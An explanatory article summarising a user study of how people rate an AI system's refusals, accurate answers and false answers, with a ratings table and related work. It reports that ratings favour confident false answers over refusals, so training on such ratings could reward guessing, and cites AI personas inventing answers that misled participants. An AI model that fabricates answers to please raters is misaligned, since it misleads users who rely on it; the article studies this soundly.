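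| Group | Accurate answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

On a five-point scale, people liked false answers 1.1 to 1.8 points more than refusals, a bigger gap than the 0.7 to 0.8 points between accurate and false answers. On a separate five-point scale, they rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones. They could therefore partly tell that the false answers were worse, but still preferred them to refusals.

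The group that saw two refusals without reasons rated an accurate answer 2.53 points higher than a refusal, and a false answer 1.76 points higher. If an accurate answer is worth 1 and a refusal 0, a false answer is worth about 0.7, so L is about −0.7. When L is negative, answering always scores higher than refusing, however unsure the system is. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train models on human ratings could therefore teach them to guess. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about accuracy tests.

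Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction with it when refusals were rare. The increase was 0.68 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.90) in the groups that saw two refusals, but only 0.18 points and not statistically significant in the groups that saw four. Even where explained refusals scored highest, they were rated more than a point below false answers.

The difference between two refusals and four matters because real safeguards can refuse more often than four times in 18, or 22%. If the detector in the Leiden study triggered a refusal for every answer it flagged, it would refuse about a third of the time. Giving reasons may not help such a system much, though the experiment didn't test a rate that high.

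People rated the system's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer. Higher ratings would have been wrong in this experiment, because the researchers chose which questions to refuse without regard to whether the answer would have been right, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. With a good detector, a higher share of the remaining answers would be accurate. The experiment shows that people don't automatically assume this, but it doesn't show whether they would notice it over weeks of use.

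Refusals also did not significantly change people's overall opinion of the system, measured at the end by ratings of qualities such as competence and trustworthiness. However, with about 120 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of up to a quarter of a point. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* also cites earlier work in which people considered a system that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as one that always made a prediction.

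Nahar and colleagues measured each person's need for cognitive closure, meaning a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. People with a high need rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling accurate answers from false ones, with a gap of 0.72 points between their accuracy ratings for the two, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need. The users who most want a system to stop refusing may therefore also be the most misled by its errors.

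### Satisfaction if errors were corrected instead

The published averages also allow a rough comparison that the researchers didn't make. Without refusals, the average rating over the 18 responses was 3.38. Suppose a detector flagged two of the nine false answers and no accurate ones, and the system refused those two questions with a reason. Based on the ratings above, the average would fall to about 3.26, even though the user would read fewer false statements. If the system instead replaced the two false answers with accurate ones, the average would rise to about 3.47.

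This assumes that people would rate each kind of response as they did in the experiment. It suggests that successful rewriting or repair would please users and that refusal would not, even when accurate. A company that tracks only satisfaction would see little reason to install a detector unless it could also correct the unsupported answers the detector flags.

Satisfaction in an experiment is a poor measure of benefit, though. The participants hadn't chosen the questions, lost nothing by believing a false answer, and rated each response immediately. Someone who had relied on false legal advice would presumably rate it differently a month later. Most participants were also experienced with computers and AI tools, and the questions excluded religion and politics.

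A study by Kaate and colleagues, described by Nahar and colleagues, comes closer to measuring harm. Participants questioned AI-generated personas, which are simulated members of a target audience. Some questions had no answer in the underlying data, and the personas invented answers to 52% of them. When a persona invented an answer, participants were significantly more likely to answer wrongly themselves, and in more than half of these cases they accepted the invented answer.

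The refusals in Nahar and colleagues' experiment also gave users little help, with no partial answer, link to the nearest passage or suggestion for rewording the question. Earlier work by Wester and colleagues found that people were less frustrated by refusals that gave more information or redirected them. A RAG system already has the retrieved passages, so it could tell the user which documents it searched and show the closest match, but Nahar and colleagues leave such designs to future research.
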